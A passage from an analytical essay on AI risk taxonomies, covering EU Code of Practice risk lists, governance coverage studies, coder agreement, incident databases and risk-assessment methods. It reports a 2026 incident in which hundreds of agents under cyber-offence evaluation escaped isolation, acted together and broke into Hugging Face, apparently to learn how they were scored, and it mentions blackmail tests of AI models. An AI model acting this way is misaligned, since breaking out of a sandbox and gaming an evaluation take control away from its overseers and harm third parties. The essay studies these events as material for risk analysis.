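| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical to nuclear weapons; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory, except for deliberate misuse |
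| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical to nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Voluntary |
| Final version, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider when compiling the long list |

The drafters kept automated AI research in the second draft by moving it under loss of human oversight, but they had no similar heading for discrimination. The final description of loss of control still mentions models that create or improve other models.

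The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains how its drafters chose the risks. Besides applying the legal definition, they considered whether a harm would arrive quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or need only a few people to cause it. For practical reasons, they also wanted risks that major international reports already recognised, that model makers could assess, and that someone had already shown how to assess at least in part. Discrimination met these criteria in December, but three months later assessing it was no longer mandatory.

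Eight of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act protested. They included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss of the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the EU's governments in the negotiations. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen, they objected that companies could now choose whether to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Their argument had three parts:

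1. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination.
2. Advanced capabilities are one test for deciding which models come under the special rules. Once a model does, its maker has to assess all of its systemic risks. The drafters had confused this test with the risks themselves.
3. Only legislators may decide the essential rules of an EU law, so the drafters had no authority to narrow this one through a code.

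The politicians also warned that the providers of the most powerful models could seriously disrupt Europe's economy and democracy if they adopted more extreme political positions or made foreign interference or election manipulation easier.

The drafters explained their reasoning most clearly in the statement they issued with the final Code, where they wrote that the "core component" of the definition is that a risk must be specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this reading poorly, because quite simple software can discriminate. The drafters mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints in the statement but did not discuss discrimination. Between March and July, they changed the text so that a company could no longer ignore discrimination and had to consider it when compiling its long list.

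The Act partly supports both sides. The phrase about capabilities appears in both the definition of systemic risk and the rules on which models qualify, so the drafters had not simply confused the two. But the legislators named discrimination in the preamble and presumably didn't mean the first test to exclude it. The drafters also can't have applied their test very strictly, since people manipulated elections long before advanced models existed. Manipulation belongs on the list only if advanced models make it considerably worse, and one could argue that they also worsen discrimination considerably if thousands of employers rely on a single model.

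*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the result a provisional compromise and notes that the four named risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns. They cover fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

### The opposite complaint

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, thought the mandatory list was too long. Its comment on the third draft, *EU AI Act* (2025), accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable but objected to the other three risks. It cited a study that had found no immediate biological risk from current models. It argued that "harmful" and "manipulation" had no agreed definitions, so each developer would choose its own, and that loss of control was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It proposed moving these three risks to the voluntary list until the next review.

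The comparison to science fiction is less convincing since Anthropic's blackmail tests, even though those tests used a fictional setting. The point about definitions is stronger, because a large company can produce some sort of report on manipulation and call it an assessment, while a small team looking for an established scientific method may not find one.

Hugging Face warned in its *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft that work on the named categories would leave too few resources for risks with better evidence behind them. The company also had an interest in lighter duties for open developers, and said so. But its complaint is useful because the company and the politicians both thought the list would redirect effort.

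### What developers already tracked

Companies were testing for most of the named risks before the Code existed, so the list partly records what they already did. Chin reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had reached consensus on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. These closely match three of the Code's four risks. Some overlap was likely because the drafters preferred risks that somebody already knew how to assess.

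Manipulation is the exception, and developers have disagreed about it. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it revised its framework in April 2025, leaving it to its usage rules and other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September. OpenAI has also signed the Code, so it has to define measurable levels of this risk for European regulators even though it had decided not to track it. If a company now runs manipulation tests it would otherwise have skipped, the official list is probably why.

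Chin examined six catastrophic risks and chose three of them (biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control) because leading developers typically test for them. The other three, which include gradual loss of control, are harder for a developer to track. A company can test whether its model explains how to grow a pathogen, but it can't learn from testing one model whether thousands of firms will hand their decisions over to AI systems. Unemployment and concentration of power are also hard to track because they depend on what everyone else does.

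Templates may spread the official categories further. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the Code, and to a lesser extent on what existing company policies have in common. A new company could reasonably start from this document, and would then inherit the choices of both the Code's drafters and the larger companies.

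### Counting what governance documents cover

Researchers at MIT and CSET have tried to measure which risks governments deal with. They used AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and other governance documents, and had a language model compare each document with the MIT repository's categories.

An earlier round covered more than 950 documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which reports preliminary findings, these were the extremes:

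| Most covered | Least covered |
|---|---|
| Governance failure | AI welfare and rights |
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of transparency | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |

The team also found that the documents covered public administration, scientific research and national security the most, and sectors such as hotels and catering, entertainment and property the least. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the researchers had extended the work to more than 1,000 documents and were also classifying them by the actors they affect, their legislative status and the stage of an AI system's life they cover.

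One of the top three results, "governance failure", is unusable. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns that the language model did not identify it reliably enough to show that the documents cover it well. The heading may be too broad, since almost any law about AI is an attempt to prevent bad governance and a model could find the subject everywhere.

*Mapping the AI governance landscape* (Snorovikhina, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the patterns as indicative and notes that most of the documents come from the United States. Many documents in the archive also have narrow purposes, which is another reason for caution. For example, we should not expect a rule on how the army buys software to mention the devaluation of artists' work.

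*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 governance instruments against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the instrument did not mention the risk, 1 that it mentioned the risk, 2 that it had some provisions against it, and 3 that it also had a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed.

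That average is not necessarily damning, because it would also be about 0.62 if every instrument dealt thoroughly with six risks and left the other 23 to somebody else. Franklin's finding that enforcement is nearly non-existent is therefore more worrying than the average. It is also one author's scoring, and others might score the same instruments differently.

### Priority or oversight

Thin coverage of a risk can mean that officials considered it and decided that others mattered more, or that they never considered it. The MIT team interprets the emphasis on model safety as a sign of where legislators are willing to devote attention and resources, but adds that the gaps may reflect a lack of attention rather than a conclusion about the risks.

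Coverage figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, but drafting records sometimes can. Discrimination is missing from the Code's mandatory list because the drafters moved it after people argued about it, not because they overlooked it. Interactions among AI systems are a less clear case. The drafters had considered them, since they listed collusion and conflict between models as possible sources of systemic risk, but they did not make them a named risk.

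There is no comparable evidence for most of the American documents. AI welfare and multi-agent risks are near the bottom of both the governance mapping and the MIT team's earlier count of research frameworks. Legislators may have covered these risks less because researchers did, or both groups may have independently thought them remote. The effect of listing would be easier to detect if a government added a risk to an official list and researchers compared how much companies tested for it before and after.

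### From categories to benchmarks

Official categories also affect the tools people build to measure risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes software that tests models and displays the results under the Code's four named risks. Its developers took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

They could not match benchmarks to legal categories directly, because the categories are broad and each benchmark measures something narrow. So they used the MIT repository to link each benchmark to a harm, and each harm to one of the four risks. They kept the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence, and limited how many items any one benchmark could contribute. This is a sensible way to fill four categories. But a user who looks only at the four scores will learn nothing about risks outside those categories,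 and could mistake a good result for evidence of overall safety.

*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) starts from a different part of the Code, its list of capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that could be sources of risk. Its researchers used several language models to match benchmark questions to the items on this list. The final version of the Code lists 14 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* praised these lists as close to the state of the art.

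A tool based on the Code's four named risks has no separate place for discrimination, but a tool based on its list of propensities does. Neither tool can reveal a danger that the drafters left off both lists. Readers can also easily turn a list of suggestions into a checklist. *Bench-2-CoP* says that companies "must" evaluate the listed capabilities and propensities, whereas the final text of the Code treats them as potential sources to consider when identifying risks.

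### Checkable duties

The main argument for a short mandatory list is that officials can check whether companies have complied. An official can see whether a company has defined a level of capability for cyber offence and tested its model against it, but it is much harder to tell whether the company has thought hard enough about everything that could go wrong. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes it a principle that companies should clearly understand how to meet each measure. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomes the Code for turning the Act's general requirements into concrete standards.

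Limited staffing strengthens this argument. The drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, but even 100 people could not examine dozens of risks in depth for every new model. A longer list might produce more paperwork and shallower tests.

A short list can still include risks that are hard to check. To test for discrimination, a company can change the names on a set of job applications and see whether the model ranks them differently. Loss of control has no test that simple. Putting it on the list has to be justified by how bad it would be, and leaving discrimination off by the legal definition or by other laws that deal with it.

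Critics charge that assessors will consider only the risks on the list, and companies have an incentive to do so. A company that adds a fifth risk has to write scenarios for it, test for it, set criteria and justify the result, and it may not release the model if the risk turns out to be unacceptable. The students who saw the pruned fault tree overlooked missing causes even without such an incentive.

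As precautions, the drafters required companies to compile the long list and to keep looking for new information after release. The first draft went further by also committing companies to exploratory testing for risks they had not yet identified. In the final text, open-ended testing is part of analysing the risks a company has already listed. This testing can still reveal unexpected risks, but testers will be looking in areas they already know.

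The list will also go out of date. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They complained that nobody at the Commission had the job of following AI developments and working out how these affected its work, and they asked for a special unit to do this.

The Commission's AI Office is well placed to check whether the critics are right, because companies must send it a report on each model's risks. It could count how many companies went on to decide whether a fifth risk was acceptable. If hardly any did, companies could still reply that no other risk met the legal definition, but the office could ask to see their long lists and the reasons for each deletion.

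## What makes a taxonomy fit for assessing risk

Leaving a risk off a list is only one way to spoil an assessment. A complete list can also mislead people if its categories overlap, if some entries are causes of others, or if two assessors would file the same event in different places. Six tests catch most of these faults:

1. The categories don't overlap. If a scam with a cloned voice fits under both "misuse" and "misinformation", anyone who adds up the probabilities counts it twice.
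2. Every case has a place, if only in an explicit catch-all category.
3. The entries are of one kind and of similar breadth. "Cyberattacks" and "a thief guesses a password" shouldn't be neighbours, because one contains the other.
4. Independent coders (the people who sort cases into categories) put the same case in the same place.
5. The compiler records links between risks, so an assessor can see when one makes another more likely.
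6. Somebody revises the taxonomy by a known procedure, and readers can tell which version they have.

Omitting the catch-all category can inflate the others. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. They used GPT-4o to sort these risks with two taxonomies. In the first, the MIT repository's seven domains, 44 per cent of the risks fell under discrimination and toxicity and 37 per cent under failures and limitations of AI systems. The second, based on the six areas of Weidinger and colleagues, has no category for system failures. GPT-4o put risks that didn't fit anywhere, such as bugs and poor accuracy, with toxic content, and that category grew to over 62 per cent. A reader who saw only this result might think developers worried mostly about offensive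 output.

### Harms, mechanisms and causes in one list

Lists often fail the third test because they mix different kinds of entry. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written from the viewpoint of Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, criticises catalogues for putting "discriminatory outcomes" next to "dataset bias" and "lack of team diversity". It classes discriminatory outcomes as a harm, dataset bias as a mechanism that produces the harm, and lack of team diversity as a root cause.

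Suppose a company's engineers all come from similar backgrounds, they don't notice that their data includes few older workers, and their software then rejects older applicants. This one course of events matches three entries on the mixed list, so an official who estimates each entry separately and adds the results will overstate the danger. An auditor has to measure the harm, test the mechanism and recommend a change to the cause, but a flat list doesn't show which entries are harms, mechanisms or causes.

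Eticas therefore lists only risks as entries and records the mechanisms under each one. For example, its entry on worse outcomes for protected groups has four mechanisms: compounded disadvantage for people in several of these groups, barriers for disabled people, poorer service for some groups, and unequal access to things like jobs and credit.

The firm's worked example concerns leaks of personal information. A model can disclose something that a user typed in, or it can reproduce personal data memorised in training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues used published disclosure results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses in none of the trials when given no example of such a leak, in 51 per cent when given one example, and in 84 per cent when given three. On the firm's severity scale, these rates score 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The overall grade follows the worst score, because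 an average would hide how sharply the disclosure rate rose after only a few examples.

Memorisation reaches the top severity at a rate of 30 per cent, against 60 per cent for disclosure, because the person whose data the model memorised may not know it is there. An assessor with a single entry called "privacy leaks" would have no reason to score the two mechanisms differently. Listing mechanisms also exposes gaps in testing. For example, Eticas lists leaks between business customers but has no test for them yet.

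The separation is sound, but Eticas's own headings don't all follow it. "Agentic AI", one of its ten top-level categories, is a kind of system. Another, "Organisational Readiness", covers a company's skills and leadership, which are causes under Eticas's own definition. Outsiders also can't check most of the method. Eticas, which sells audits, has published its severity thresholds only for the leak example, and 38 of its 70 risks are still unpublished drafts.

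Its rule for how broad each entry should be is clearer than most. The firm splits a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. This keeps an auditor's workload even across entries, but it doesn't make the entries equally likely or equally harmful, so anyone who estimates probabilities from the list still has to worry about partition dependence.

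### Would two people sort an incident the same way?

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into "accident" and "misuse" and agree on 80. If each uses both labels equally often, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

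Some published agreement scores are close to perfect, but they come from favourable conditions. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on all of them. The sample is small, and the paper discloses that the engineer wrote one of the works it cites. In two of the incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations. The invention belonged in one class and the resulting legal liability in another, and both coders chose the class for liability. Unless the definitions require this, a third coder might reasonably choose the class for invention.

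*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by listing symptoms, root causes and remedies separately. Two of its authors reached agreement scores of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.89 on the three lists, which were the best of several rounds. They also had access to discussions among the engineers who dealt with each failure, which people outside a company rarely see.

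Without such records, causes are hard to establish. When experts labelled 41 incidents for *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), they marked just over half of the labels as "potential" rather than "known". *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its coders sorted a random 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children, and their agreement before discussion was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on the type of failure.

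Harm is sometimes the harder part to classify, however. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, had three coders describe five security incidents with a taxonomy they had designed. On average, the coders shared 71 per cent of the tags that any of them gave an incident, with no correction for chance. They disagreed most about harm, and two of the three had much less background in classifying it than the third. Training might therefore reduce the disagreement, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, found that guiding questions reduced the variation between coders but didn't remove it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) attributes part of the remaining variation to the coders' different cultures and personal experiences.

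Language models can sort thousands of incidents cheaply, but results so far are mixed. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders in the security study was only about 0.55. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports much better figures for a narrower job, identifying which work tasks an incident involved. Two researchers checked a model's labels on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.89 between them. The model's kappa against their joint verdict was 0.76. They then improved the instructions and ran the model on the same 100 incidents, and its kappa rose to 0.97. The 0.76 is the better guide to how the model would do on new cases, because the researchers already knew the right labels for these incidents when they revised the instructions.

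Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4o their own instructions for assigning the risks in the MIT repository to domains. In 83 per cent of cases, it chose the same domain that the MIT team had assigned by hand. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to an outside check on the MIT team's coding, and many of the mismatches look like faults in the categories. For example, one entry is about how AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. The MIT team filed it under discrimination and GPT-4o under misinformation, and either seems fair.

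Disagreement among labelers can also help improve definitions and identify ambiguous cases. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, had volunteers label real cases, compare their answers, and rewrite the definitions wherever their answers differed. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope", and treats a case as ambiguous when the models disagree. This check is useful, but models trained on similar text may also agree on the same mistake.

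### Checking catalogues against events

A taxonomy can pass all six tests and still direct attention to the wrong things. One way to check is to compare catalogues with what has gone wrong so far. Rao and colleagues sorted three sources into the MIT repository's seven domains: the risks in developers' model cards, 967 risks from an earlier version of the repository, and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The table shows the share of each source that fell into five of those domains.

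| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two domains, discrimination and system failures, made up about half the incidents and four fifths of the developers' risks. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation. The gap is clearest for developers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of the incidents, more than three times the share of developers' risks that involved malicious use of any kind.

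The developers' figures partly measure copying, though. Of 461,181 model cards, only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Most had kept the template's request for information about risks. The comparison counts a risk every time it appears, so a paragraph that a thousand developers copied has a thousand times the weight of one that appears once.

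The evidence of a blind spot among researchers is weaker. Malicious use's share of the researchers' risks is only five percentage points below its share of the incidents, and GPT-4o sorted the incidents while the MIT team sorted the researchers' risks by hand. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the repository, it put 32 risks, about 3 per cent of the total, under malicious use that the MIT team had placed elsewhere. The difference in coders might therefore explain a good part of the gap. Like any count of entries, these shares also aren't forecasts.

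Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, relied on people for the sorting. They took incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, and kept the 499 in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. Two of the authors trained together on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and met from time to time to settle every disagreement. They don't report how often they disagreed. Each incident could have up to two harms and any number of "failure modes", meaning the technical or human problems behind it:

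| Stage at which the failure arose | Occurrences | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses that the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

Most of the reported incidents harmed people who had not chosen to use the system, such as the subjects of fake pornography. An assessor should therefore also test for harm to people other than users, since checking whether a model gives accurate answers mainly protects its users.

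The study also shows that, for generative AI at least, earlier taxonomies covered who might get hurt better than how it might happen. Li and colleagues began with harms from those taxonomies and, after reading 499 incidents, had to add only one that they hadn't found in the literature. They call it "overburdening ecosystems", as when magazines closed their online submissions after a flood of machine-written stories. The existing list of failures dealt with engineering, so the researchers had to add several kinds of misuse and careless use.

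Incident collections are distorted because they record single events that reached the public, so they contain many deepfakes and few slow changes, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. They also omit much of what companies discover privately. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed that someone had. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

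Incident counts can also mislead because entries differ in how many cases they cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged American users' suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two entries described one person each, but the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few summarised a problem across a whole service. Even the larger figure wouldn't show that chatbots had become more dangerous, since more people may have used them or journalists may have looked harder. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate the number of people exposed separately from the harm.

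None of these comparisons can test a list of catastrophes, because no database contains incidents of a risk that would end civilisation. A compiler who removed every entry without a recorded incident would keep only harms that have already happened.

### Tests that conflict

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) ask in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* whether categories can be exclusive and exhaustive without being too coarse to be informative. Critch and Russell's example of sorting by prime-numbered days is the extreme case, because coders would agree almost perfectly but an assessor would learn nothing. Finer categories are more informative but create more boundaries for coders to disagree about.

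Keeping categories separate also conflicts with recording the links between them. When lawyers submitted briefs without checking for cases that a model had invented, Li and colleagues coded both the invention and the failure to check, because neither would have caused the harm alone. A coder who had to choose one would not have recorded that fixing either could have prevented the harm. Bieringer and colleagues handle this by recording weaknesses and incidents separately and linking them, so that one weakness can be linked to many incidents and one incident to several weaknesses.

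Revision makes comparison over time harder. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other", but if the compilers add a new category, its numbers will jump in the year they add it. Eticas redirects its old identifiers to the new ones and records in each audit which version it used. This helps people find the right entry but doesn't make the results comparable. Since the leak example, the firm has renamed the risk and broadened it from personal to sensitive information, so an E from the old version and an E from the new one may describe different problems. Even careful compilers can lose track of how many risks they list. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement of its December 2025 update puts the repository at over 1,700 risks in one paragraph and over 1,600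 in another.

Which tests should take priority depends on what the taxonomy is for. Someone searching for overlooked dangers needs wide coverage, links and frequent revision, but can tolerate overlap because reading about the same risk twice takes only a few minutes. The AI Incident Database reasonably offers several taxonomies at once for this purpose. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its founders assumed that sensible people would classify the same incident differently, and nobody has yet applied any of the taxonomies to the whole database.

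Overlapping entries, entries of very different breadth, and the lack of a catch-all are serious faults in a taxonomy used to estimate probabilities. Links between risks matter too, because risks with a common cause aren't independent. Revision is less urgent, since forecasters can work from an old version as long as they all use the same one.

When a taxonomy is used to set legal duties, agreement between coders matters most. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident" within 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, within 10 days if somebody dies, and within 15 days otherwise. If an AI system blacks out a region and a patient on a ventilator dies, both shorter deadlines seem to apply. That overlap is harmless if there is a rule for which deadline to follow. Disagreement between officials about what counts as critical infrastructure would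 be a bigger problem, because a company might then break the law without knowing it. A catch-all category is also hard to use as a legal duty, because officials can hardly check whether a company has fulfilled it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for their skill at cyberattacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had compared loss of control to science fiction. METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

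Here is how four of the schemes would classify the incident:

| Scheme | Category | What fits badly | What an assessor would have looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by an AI, on purpose, before deployment | The agents acted on purpose but OpenAI didn't, and the harm had already reached another company | Deliberate harmful behaviour during testing |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs, or organizational risks | The agents' conduct and the failed isolation were both necessary | Agents that chase a score by forbidden means, or weak security and oversight |
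| Critch and Russell | "Worse than expected", or "willful indifference" | The harm was far smaller than the society-wide harms the tree is for | What OpenAI expected, and whether it ignored warnings |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence and loss of control | The Code's steps lead up to a release, but the harm came from a test | Skill at hacking, and whether people could still direct and stop the model |

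The schemes disagree most about whose intentions count. In the MIT taxonomy, the AI is the cause of this incident, so the natural reading is that its intent counts, and the break-in was deliberate. Critch and Russell ask about the creators, who meant no harm. Their category for the incident then depends on which risk OpenAI is supposed to have foreseen. OpenAI signed the EU's Code, which commits it to assessing both cyber offence and loss of control. If that counts as foreseeing the risk, the incident belongs under "willful indifference". It was "worse than expected" if OpenAI had to foresee that this particular test would go wrong. "Willful indifference" seems harsh for a company that was measuring the danger at the time, unless somebody shows that it ignored a warning about the isolation.

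An assessor using any one of these schemes might have come close to the problem but missed it. Under "cyber offence", she would want to know how well the model can attack a network, so she would run an evaluation much like the one that went wrong. Under "loss of control", she might check whether the model resists being shut down. Neither heading would necessarily lead her to treat the evaluation itself as a hazard. The MIT taxonomy has a category for harm before deployment, but few of the repository's risks are in it, and an assessor who set priorities by that count would have looked there last. Organizational risk is probably the most useful heading here, because it directs attention to the isolation, which OpenAI could have tested before it started the agents.

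None of the categories in the table covers the fact that hundreds of agents acted together. Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" is for technology without a single accountable creator, so it doesn't fit these agents, which were all OpenAI's. The MIT domain taxonomy covers multi-agent risks, and Chin's profiles distinguish one agent from several. An assessor using either might have tested the agents as a group. Someone counting incidents would still have to decide whether this was one break-in or 700, a question that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved.

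The choice of category can also determine whether a company must report an incident. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody would not qualify in this category. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. This requirement excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the agents had deceived OpenAI, lawyers could have argued over whether a test of hacking skill counts as such an evaluation.

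## Judging first, or alternating between listing and judging

An assessor at OpenAI who worked from one of those lists could easily have overlooked the danger posed by the evaluation itself. She might have noticed it if she had first asked what the company's tests must never damage, or if she had kept questioning the engineers while they planned the test. Risk analysts have methods for both approaches, and both compete with the thesis that listing should come first. The older practice of dividing an assessment into separate stages resembles that thesis but supports only part of it.

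An invented case makes the methods easier to compare. A hospital is thinking of giving an AI agent access to its scheduling system. The agent would book, move and cancel appointments and send messages to patients. The managers want it because one appointment slot in ten goes unused.

### Separate stages

In the 1970s, Americans argued bitterly about how the government should regulate saccharin, asbestos and other substances that might harm health. Some critics wanted to take risk assessment away from the agencies that wrote the rules, and Congress asked for a study. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually known as the Red Book.

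The Red Book distinguishes risk assessment from risk management. Assessors use the available facts to estimate how exposure to a substance affects health. Managers combine the assessment with economic, social and political considerations and decide what to do. A full assessment has four steps: determining whether the substance causes a particular illness, how the chance of illness changes with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. Although the committee called the first step "hazard identification", the assessors don't list hazards themselves, but start with one substance that somebody has already picked from a list other people made.

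In the Red Book, a National Academies committee asked for a "clear conceptual distinction" between the two jobs but declined to recommend any particular organisational arrangement, though people often cite the book as a demand that separate organisations do them. The committee had looked at four federal agencies and found no clear evidence that separating the staff kept policy out of the science. Most agencies had made little effort to keep the two groups sharply apart. The committee opposed moving risk assessment to an outside body, which a bill in Congress would have done.

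One of its reasons was that assessors and managers need to talk to each other. Suppose the hospital's agent would make 400 changes a day and get 1 per cent of them wrong, or four a day. If a clerk had to approve each change and caught three mistakes in four, only one a day would get through. The assessors can't calculate that lower figure until somebody tells them that a clerk is an option. The managers need to hear from the assessors how uncertain the 1 per cent is.

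The committee recommended that the assessors stay in the agencies, and that each agency write down its assessment before deciding whether to regulate. The assessment should separate the scientific evidence from the policy choices, and independent scientists should then review it. The committee accepted that assessors make some policy choices themselves, for example when they choose a mathematical model to estimate the effects of low doses from data on high doses. It wanted general guidelines to settle such choices in advance, and it asked Congress to set up an independent scientific board to draft them.

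At the hospital, assessors following this approach might go through the MIT repository's 24 subdomains before the managers decide anything. Most would be a waste of time, but "unequal performance across groups" could lead them to check whom the agent double-books. They might find that it double-books patients who often miss appointments, many of whom are poor and depend on unreliable buses. When both patients booked for a slot turn up, one has to wait. Each patient sees only a single long wait, so nobody has complained about a pattern, and the hospital might never have found it without the list.

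The list would not help the hospital decide whether it needs an agent. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) describes a similar gap in the plans for storing nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government spent billions of dollars studying proposed underground sites. Yet regulators had judged surface storage acceptably safe well into the next century, and nobody had thoroughly compared the costs and risks of continuing it with those of burying the waste. Many Nevadans also thought it unfair to send waste to a state that had no nuclear power plants and had already hosted the country's nuclear tests. A better estimate of leaks would not have answered either objection. When one group chooses the question and another answers it, the second group can work carefully for years on a poorly chosen question.

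The Red Book therefore supports the temporal version of the thesis only in part. It puts the written assessment before the decision, but the assessment includes likelihood, so only the judgement about what to do has to wait. It supports the institutional version even less, because its committee looked for a benefit from separating the staff and found no clear evidence of one.

### Starting with values

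The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people usually start with the options in front of them and ask which is best. He advised them to start with what they want to achieve and then look for options. He suggested they work out what they want by asking why each aim matters, and to keep asking until they reach something that matters for its own sake.

The hospital's managers want fewer empty slots. If they ask why, the answer is that doctors can then treat more patients, and if they ask why that matters, the answer is that patients will be healthier. Once they see that health is the real aim, they may notice that an agent could fill every slot with routine check-ups while seriously ill people wait. They may also think of other ways to improve patients' health, such as evening clinics.

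A project on Florida's Everglades worked in much this way. According to the National Academies, more than 100 scientists considered how to manage the region's water, which affected endangered species, city drinking water and sugar growers. They first developed a shared picture of the ecosystem they wanted, then looked for ways to achieve it, instead of starting with the risks. They came up with policies nobody had considered before.

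But people often overlook much of what they value. Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney himself reported in 2008 that participants asked to name their objectives in a decision left out nearly half of those they later picked from a list as relevant. The participants rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as the ones they had thought of. This is good evidence for showing people a list early, even when the method is supposed to start with their values.

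### Deriving hazards from losses

Safety engineers have turned the same idea into a detailed procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), it is meant to catch accidents in which every part works as designed. In one example, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The motion of car ferries in Washington state set off the devices, and the cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems, each of which may do exactly what its developers trained it to do and still contribute to a loss.

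STPA has four steps.

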